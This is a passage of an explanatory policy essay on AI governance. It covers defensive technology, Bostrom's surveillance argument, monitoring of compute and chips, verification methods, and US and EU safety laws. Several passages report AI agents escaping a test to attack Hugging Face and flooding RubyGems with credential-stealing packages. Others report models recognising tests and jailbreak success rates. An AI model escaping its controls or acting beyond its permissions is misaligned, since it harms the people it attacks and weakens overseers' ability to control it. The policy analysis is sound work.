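Defending computers is harder than slowing an epidemic because an attacker may need only one weak point. Suppose he wants a set of patient records from any of 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping him out. If the outcomes are independent, he has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>) of getting into at least one, so a high average level of security doesn't help much.

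Defenders may also need much longer to fix a weakness than attackers need to exploit it. Chuang and colleagues report a weakness in Intel's current processors that a software update cannot fix. A complete repair would require new chips, while an attacker needs a few hundred dollars' worth of secondhand equipment. The delay is more harmful when data is stolen, because a patch can prevent further thefts but cannot undo earlier ones.

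Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if superintelligence might arrive within about six years, there isn't enough time to build all these defenses, so governments also have to slow down dangerous development. One of two possible measures he offers in response is for courts to hold people liable for catastrophic harm from AI, including the system's users and developers and even the owners of computers that it hacked and used in the attack. A hospital with poor security might then have to pay for damage done through its machines. This would give it a strong incentive to improve their security, but could seem unfair because the hospital was itself a victim of the hack.

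If liability were not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so governments would struggle to exempt their militaries.

These proposals show that Buterin does not expect defensive technology to work alone. Liability requires courts, and the chip plan would need governments to make manufacturers cooperate. The chip plan would also give a few international bodies enormous power over AI, which is hard to reconcile with his distrust of central control. He regards both measures as temporary because he expects tasks that need a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

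Defensive technology also needs money. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, launched a program for defensive technology inspired by Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him. Start-ups can sell security software, but clean air in a train station protects passengers who paid nothing for it. Buterin accepts that many of these projects lack a natural business model, and that decentralization makes this problem worse, since a company can't easily charge for something it doesn't control.

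Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, which uses a shared pool of money to favor projects with many supporters. To calculate a project's funding, one takes the square root of each donation, adds the roots and squares the total. If 100 people give $1 each, the project should receive 100<sup>2</sup>, or $10,000, with $9,900 coming from the pool. If one person gives $100, it receives only $100. This makes it harder for rich donors to decide which projects get funded, but Buterin acknowledges the criticism that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest, in which obscure but essential software gets nothing.

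The funding pool also needs a source of money, and taxes are more dependable than the generosity of wealthy technologists. Buterin worries that state funding brings central planning, which is a reasonable concern if officials choose which vaccine or encryption system everyone must use. The concern is much weaker when the government pays for air filters in schools or publishes a standard that anyone can use to check a company's claims, as NIST did. Neither requires the government to collect personal information.

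## Safety measures that depend on watching people and computers

Buterin hopes that better defenses will make central control unnecessary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a harder case, in which somebody invents a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argues that a society could reliably survive such an invention only by watching everyone all the time. Proposals to monitor AI are much milder, but they also require people to give up some freedom for safety.

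### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can uninvent a technology once it has been drawn. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom considers it lucky that these are hard to make.

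His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means at least 15 percent of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Three features of today's world make it vulnerable:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal.
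- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have very different motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group and cannot be deterred. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99 percent of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities. Persuasion would not help much either. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because even a few of them could cause a catastrophe with a sufficiently destructive invention.

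The remaining option is policing that could stop nearly every attack before it happens. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Policing citizens would not stop governments from using a civilization-destroying technology against one another, so he says the world would also need global governance strong enough to restrain states.

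Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the more likely the hypothesis is, the more reason people have to favor surveillance, but he does not judge whether this outweighs the reasons against it. For now he suggests narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in certain biology laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

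*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is therefore unfair to call Bostrom's plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote", as a commenter on that essay points out. But Bostrom also argues that waiting is risky, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Governments might have to build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is a risk even if nobody intends to use the full system.

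### The danger of permanent tyranny

Surveillance that lets a government stop every terrorist plot also lets it stop any attempt to overthrow it. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects worldwide surveillance because it could lock in a totalitarian regime.

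Even a small annual risk becomes large if there is no way back. Suppose the chance that a tyrant takes over the system is 0.5 percent a year. Over a century, the chance is

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 39%

A country without a surveillance system might also fall to a tyrant, but its people could hope to remove him. Bostrom's supporters can reply that a civilization destroyed by a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, may not recover either. Weighing the two dangers depends on how likely each one is, which nobody knows.

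In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Other critics doubt that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Identifying dangerous research before anyone completes it, where possible, would also be more efficient than watching eight billion people afterwards. Bostrom accepts that societies can slow particular technologies, but expects people will eventually make most discoveries anyway.

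He thinks better design could make surveillance safer. For example, several independent bodies might have to approve its use, and officials might see only the information they need. This would help against a dishonest official, but much less against a government that controlled all of those bodies.

Bostrom's AI example is the kind of race between developers that Armstrong and colleagues modeled. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to help, because few organizations can take part in such a race. Unlike the imaginary bomb, a frontier model also takes thousands of specialized chips to train. Most proposals for monitoring AI therefore start with computers.

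### Five kinds of monitoring

The table lists the main proposals from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | Who is under observation | What the record contains | Who sees it | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large data centers | Owners of the biggest facilities | Location, number of chips, power use | A regulator | A large facility that its owner has not declared |
| Identity checks on buyers of compute | Companies and people who rent many chips | Name, real owner, stated purpose, hours used | The cloud company, and a regulator for large customers | A banned buyer, or an undeclared training run on rented chips |
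| Chips that report on themselves | Whoever has the chip | Approximate location or amount of computation | The manufacturer or a regulator | Smuggled chips, or more computation than a license allows |
| Scanning of conversations | Every user of a chatbot | Questions, answers and account details | Software, then the company's reviewers | Users who seek help with crimes |
| Reports to police | Users the company considers dangerous | A name and parts of conversations | Police, and any agency they share it with | A person planning violence |

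**Registers.** A register of data centers reveals almost nothing about individuals. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, companies had to report computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, very roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticizes such rules for depending on companies to report honestly. He found no independent technical check on reported computing power in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

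Outsiders can find some of the missing information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch located the buildings for just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

**Identity checks.** Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, in order to send bills. They could warn a regulator when a customer approached a limit, without reading the customer's data or code. Customers could get around this by using several companies. Take a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and suppose a developer gets 40 percent of that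 in practice:

10<sup>25</sup> / (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

If each cloud company reported customers who used more than a million chip-hours, a developer could divide the work among ten companies and stay below the threshold at each. To catch this, the companies would have to pool their customer records, which together would reveal much more than any one company's bills.

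**Reporting chips.** A chip can help prove where it is because no signal travels faster than light. A server with a known location sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. If it arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most

0.004 × 300,000 / 2 = 600 km away

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip in Shanghai could not appear to be in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, because its answer would take at least 25 milliseconds to reach a server there. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

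The US Congress has been considering a weaker version of this idea in the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March, without requiring manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that periodic inspections could satisfy the March version instead, but objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection they knew was coming. She has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors use short notice for this reason.

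The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defense package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

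**Scanning conversations.** A developer that scans conversations for misuse, as Anthropic does with its ordinary customers, has to watch all its users to find the few who misuse its service. Scanning can catch someone who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a cyberattack, and closing that person's account does not harm innocent users. The harm comes from wrongly flagged conversations and from the archive of stored ones. If a service had 100 million conversations a day and its software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have 10,000 innocent conversations to read daily. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, so even a well-behaved reviewer would learn a lot about them.

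A developer can make fewer mistakes when scanning conversations by learning more about each user. A request for information about a poison looks more suspicious if the user has also been searching for a neighbor's address. But the developer has to read the user's search history as well as the conversation to see this, so more accurate scanning can mean less privacy.

**Reports to police.** A user faces more serious consequences when the company tells the police. Investigators got a warrant to identify the ChatGPT user who asked about Sherlock Holmes. A company that reports a user on its own initiative does not need one, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If Congress ordered companies to search every conversation, courts might decide that the companies were acting for the government and that the amendment applied to them.

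A report might prevent a murder, and few people would object to one about a specific threat that someone seemed about to carry out. A lower threshold would also lead to reports on novelists, security researchers and people who were merely angry. The border stop of Carlyn Williams showed that one official's suspicion about a person can spread to other agencies' systems. If the company made a mistake, it could restore the person's account, but it could not make every agency delete the report.

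### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against controlling the spread of AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They call such efforts nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy. Examples include requiring licenses to build powerful models and banning open-weight models.

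Much of the knowledge needed to build capable models is public, and training gets cheaper every year. Critics of this monitoring argue that more and more people can therefore break the rules, and a government that wants to keep stopping them has to use increasingly harsh measures. Meanwhile, a few companies and agencies gain control of a technology that everyone depends on. If most products use the same model, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. And if someone steals the model, a society that relied on keeping it locked up may have few other defenses.

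Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, so that an attack does less harm whoever carries it out. Hospitals can find and fix weaknesses in their software, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments can fund early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. These measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the future of AI. Resilience still requires some monitoring, since a DNA company has to know who its customers are, but the monitoring focuses on dangerous materials instead of everyone's computer use.

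They also argue from principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count predictions of an AI catastrophe among these beliefs because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate the risk.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the same institute, describes how far enforcement might go. It argues that because open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, governments would have to restrict them, and even online access to capable commercial models, to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's reach. The paper raises the concern that officials would end up deciding which research people may publish, and it asks supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

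Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strongest when the threat is criminals using AI that works as intended. It is weaker when the threat is loss of control, which they consider speculative. They argue that organizations will not give an AI system important tasks until it has proved reliable on smaller ones. In 2026, however, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had entrusted them with such tasks. Resilience, in the form of stronger security at Hugging Face, would still have limited the damage. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that making powerful AI widely available could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one were possible.

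They also admit that American government is bad at the sustained work resilience requires. Congress has to provide the money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools have to act. This makes it tempting for a president to restrict a few AI companies instead.

### Can governments watch data centers without watching people?

Supporters of compute monitoring can reply that inspecting a few large data centers is far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera. The owners are rich companies with lawyers, and an inspector can count chips without learning anything about private citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe export controls on chips as a modest intervention.

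Building the largest AI systems requires advanced chips, whose production is a physical bottleneck somewhat like enriched uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced processors. Regulators could follow new chips from the factory to the data center. The objection that AI has no such bottleneck does hold once someone has trained a model and published its weights, since anyone can copy the file.

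Falling training costs also make monitoring harder. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a data center would have to be for outsiders to overlook it. The last column of the table below uses the same assumption about H100 chips as before.

| Size of data center | What shows from outside | Can a satellite find it? | Time to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100 chips | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | Usually | About 1 month |
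| 1,000 H100 chips | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | With difficulty | About 10 months |
| 100 H100 chips | Little, since it fits in a 12-meter container | No | About 8 years |

Monitoring is easier at present because a facility small enough to hide would take a long time to train a large model. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A job that needs 10,000 chips for a month today would need about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. It would then no longer require a building visible to satellites and could be done in a container they can't find.

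These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide their facilities. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities as large as 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The estimate that satellites can detect facilities with as few as 10,000 chips also rests on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. However, developers can already train models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, according to Ansari, so there may be no single building to find.

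Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold. A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, one of eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, which a university department might own. When investigators can no longer find violators by their buildings, they have to gather information about people. Several of the eight proposals use informants and interviews to find hidden chips, and two would monitor where AI researchers work.

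Open-weight models make it harder to watch computers without also watching people. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and Buterin runs a useful one on his laptop. A criminal who did the same would not appear in a register of data centers, and no company would be scanning his conversations. To catch him through his use of AI, the authorities would have to watch private computers, which is much closer to Bostrom's Panopticon than to inspecting TSMC's factories.

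A regulator can monitor the training of the largest new models without monitoring the public. This would show who is training those models and perhaps allow the regulator to delay them, but it would not keep last year's abilities away from everyone. A legislature could keep monitoring this narrow by putting the threshold for it into a statute, so that an agency would need a public vote to extend monitoring to smaller computers.

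### Checking compliance without exposing data

Developers do not want inspectors to see their code, training data or customers' conversations. Some verification methods would let developers prove that they followed a rule without showing these things. These methods rely on a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing the file even slightly changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

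Suppose a developer has promised to train a model only on approved data. A check could work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model and gives the inspector a hash of each saved version and of the data.
2. Later, the inspector picks a short stretch of the training at random.
3. The developer loads the saved model and data for that stretch into sealed hardware.
4. A program in the sealed hardware confirms that the hashes match, repeats the training and compares the result with the developer's record, allowing for tiny rounding differences.
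5. The inspector learns only whether the stretch passed.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) sets out an algorithm for this kind of check on one block of training. The inspector can repeat a random sample of stretches instead of all of them. If the developer cheated in 1 percent of the stretches, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of catching it, but only a 3 percent chance if the developer cheated in just one stretch out of 10,000.

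A developer could also keep accurate records of one training run while carrying out another in secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this by monitoring the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world, which avoids having to trust the chips themselves. The method produces raw evidence of what the computers were doing, which inspectors would still have to check against the rules.

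That is an advantage, because the attack by Chuang and colleagues needs only cheap equipment and access to the machine, and here the machine's owner is the one who might cheat. Ansari thinks the aim should be hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware that nobody can break.

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to enforce AI rules. The simplest ones are ready, including cloud billing records, measurements of electricity use and visits by inspectors. Identity checks, chip registers and software location tests need engineering work but no new science. Proof of how a developer trained a model, and sealed hardware secure enough for a regulator to rely on, still need research. According to his sources, Nvidia's sealed mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, while a frontier model may need thousands. A system requiring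 several governments to approve a training run jointly exists only as an idea.

The methods that are ready now mostly show inspectors that a facility is large and busy, not whether it is training a dangerous model or simulating the weather. Software that uses power consumption and network traffic to distinguish between such workloads has reached 95 percent accuracy, but only when operators were not trying to fool it.

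A meter built into each chip would help most as training moved to smaller facilities, because it would work the same way in a container as in a giant data center. It would count operations without recording what they were for. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and another 4 years to get them into enough of the world's chips. Even if this took only 5.5 years, the shortest time in that estimate, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would by then need about two dozen at the rate of improvement assumed above. The meters would then have to be in nearly every AI chip, including those in universities and small companies, and older chips would still have none.

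## How mandatory testing and disclosure are meant to work

An inspector can see that a data center is large and busy, but someone has to test the model running there to learn whether it could help build a biological weapon. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make developers assess such dangers and disclose what they find. These laws mainly deal with loss of control over AI and misuse by criminals. Like the companies' voluntary frameworks, they offer little protection from a state that watches its citizens with a model that works as intended.

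### What the laws require

Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue has trained a new model and wants to sell it in the United States and Europe. It first has to work out which laws apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU's compute threshold for its strictest rules is ten times lower, and regulators can add smaller models that they consider a systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from May 2026 that only three models exceed California's threshold and about fifteen more exceed the EU's. The true numbers may be higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret.

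The company then writes a safety framework, assesses the model's risks and publishes a summary. Under SB 53 it still chooses its own tests and decides what result would be unacceptable, as companies did when frameworks were voluntary, but it must now follow its framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an early accusation that a company failed to do so. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. If the group is right, SB 53 has made a company's promise binding. Companies may respond to the law by committing to less in their frameworks.

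The laws differ most on outside checks. In California and New York, a developer only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Earlier versions of both bills made an outside check compulsory, but legislators removed the requirement, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts.

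| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Audits begin in January 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | As in California | Large developers, much as in California | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or that the regulator selects |
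| What they must do | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments | As in California | As in California | Test models, reduce risks and protect models from theft |
| Outside check | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit | Expected under the code, with exceptions; the regulator can also test models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | As in California | 2 to 15 days under the code |
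| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

For the company with $40 billion in revenue, 3 percent would be $1.2 billion. The company would bring in enough revenue to cover the largest Illinois fine in about 40 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can seek that fine, and private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. An American fine would therefore hurt the company mainly through bad publicity, unless a state could count many separate violations.

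### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has hardly begun, and there is no public record of a fine under any of these four laws.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has the strongest powers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office first demands documents from the developer. If the response is inadequate, it can test the model itself, order the developer to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks the maximum fine.

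Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first requests to August 24, 2026, though Mondaq gives August 29. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide them and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The office sent a smaller set of questions, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, to developers of some of the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

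California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the breach of Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit apparently does not rely on the state's new AI law. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

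Older laws like these can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw. But a judge applies them after something has gone wrong, so they give developers little guidance about how much testing is enough.

### The breach that SB 53 missed

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it did not cover the best-known incident of its first year, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company without physically hurting anyone. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, criticizes SB 53's definition of these incidents. A developer must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Another category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, but only if this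 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge.

OpenAI did report the breach to the EU, where the rules are also unclear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, where "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, and the internal model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. The case for applying the Act was stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale during the incident. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials.

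LawAI recommends that California require reports of observable events, such as a model escaping its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not they cause harm. This change is sensible because a developer can recognize an escape much more reliably than a "materially increased" risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has asked the state to strengthen it.

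The gap illustrates the Collingridge dilemma. Lawmakers can control a new technology fairly easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology may be too widespread to change easily. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Two years later, after the breach, he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

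Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because of this dilemma. From Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he expects that a rigid list of requirements could easily direct 95 percent of the effort to things that hardly matter and leave out some of the biggest risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, hoping they would provide the evidence for stricter ones. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 on similar grounds, since companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims.

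This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but a disclosure law only produces evidence about what it covers. California would have learned about the July breach even without SB 53, because the companies announced it. Legislators could reduce the problem by letting an agency add new kinds of incident without another bill, as LawAI suggests. The agency would then have more power, so the legislature would need to limit what it could add.

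### Amodei's proposal

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) gives the details. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions but has no public product.

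The process would work like this:

1. The developer tests its models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse.
2. It publishes the results when it releases a significantly more capable model, and reports on its overall risks at least every six months. The reports also cover substantially riskier models that it uses only internally.
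3. An independent evaluator reads the uncensored report, examines the most capable models and questions the developer. The evaluator then publishes a review that says where it disagrees.
4. A government agency checks that the developer has published everything required, that the evaluator was qualified and independent, and that it had enough time and access. The agency also looks at whether the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.
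5. If the developer fails any of these checks, the agency can seek a fine or a ban on releasing more models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it can seek limits on a model that people already use.

Developers would also have to certify each year that they had followed their frameworks, and penalties would grow with their worldwide revenue.

In his essay, Amodei says the government should have the power to block a dangerous model or reverse its release. Anthropic is more cautious in its framework, where it presents the blocking power as one of several options and says lawmakers could begin with something lighter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the framework still goes further than a proposal OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release.

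The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so blocking a release would not have prevented it. Anthropic's framework also might not have required OpenAI to report the breach, because its definition of an incident closely resembles California's. Amodei later called for risk assessments before training and internal use, which would address the first and more important gap.

Critics of regulation, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, argue that regulators rarely know enough to make good decisions about a complicated industry. Amodei takes this objection seriously and would have specialists examine the model, with the agency acting only on specific failures, not on its own opinion of the risk. The agency still depends on how thoroughly the specialists examine the model. LawAI warns that under SB 53, a developer can limit what the state learns about internal models by assessing them less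 thoroughly. An evaluator with direct access to the models would make that harder.

New rules could also protect large companies from competition. If testing and reporting cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $40 billion would spend 0.025 percent. The thresholds avoid most of this problem by exempting nearly all start-ups. The industry's behavior also counts against the idea that such rules favor large companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes an industry letter criticizing a bill that would require yearly outside audits, though Anthropic broke with its peers over the bill. A company about to cross the threshold would still face a sudden burden, which lawmakers could soften by phasing in the duties.

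### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Aircraft engineers know which forces act on a wing and can calculate how strong it needs to be. US rules require an airliner's structure to withstand, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The manufacturer can bend a real wing until it breaks and compare the result with the calculation. Other wings of the same design and materials will behave in nearly the same way.

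AI evaluators have nothing comparable to that load. They cannot say how persuasive, persistent or inventive a user will be, and the result of a test depends heavily on how hard they try. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that skilled attackers could still get past the safeguards of AI models about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then:

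1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067

| Attempts the evaluator makes | Chance of getting past the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 50 | 97% |

The same model would look safe after one attempt to break its safeguards and clearly unsafe after 50. Real attempts are not independent, and newer models may resist better. But a pass would mean nothing unless the regulator specified how much effort the test required, and a criminal could always try harder than that.

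Even a perfect test score leaves a lot of uncertainty. A model that fails 0.3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all of 1,000 independent tests (0.997<sup>1,000</sup>). With a million uses a day, it would fail about 3,000 times daily. Aircraft manufacturers would face the same problem if they relied only on test flights, but they can also draw on well-understood physics and failure rates for individual parts. AI researchers cannot yet calculate a model's behavior from its parts. Some models also recognize that they are being tested.

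A certified aircraft also stays much the same until its owner modifies it, and modifications need approval. But users connect AI models to new tools and give them untested tasks. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) objects that certifying whole AI systems therefore leads to continuous government oversight of their behavior. He would rather regulate access to the most dangerous abilities, for example by checking the identity of users who want them. This would help against criminals, but not against a model that escapes during a test, when there is no customer to check.

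Because of these differences, a law that blocks dangerous models needs scientific progress to work well. If the agency had to defend its decision in court, the developer's lawyers could ask why 50 attempts were the right number and whether the test predicts anything about real attacks. With weak tests, the agency would either let dangerous models through or block safe ones without good evidence. Anthropic admits that independent evaluation is not yet a mature field, and wants governments to fund evaluators and develop standards for them. President Trump's June executive order told agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Secrecy can stop developers from training models to pass the tests, but it also stops most scientists from checking whether the tests measure the right thing.

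Other rules can take effect before tests improve. A developer can protect its model's weights, report an escape and let employees raise concerns without punishment, even if nobody can measure how dangerous the model is. Aviation is a better guide for these rules. Early regulators knew far less about aircraft than regulators do today, and investigators learned a great deal from crashes and near misses. LawAI wants California to be able to demand records and testimony after an AI incident, examine the systems involved and publish what it finds. It also suggests that the EU consider shielding companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. Such rules would produce some of the knowledge that better tests require, but they would not help if the first accident were too severe to recover from.

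### Who pays the evaluator

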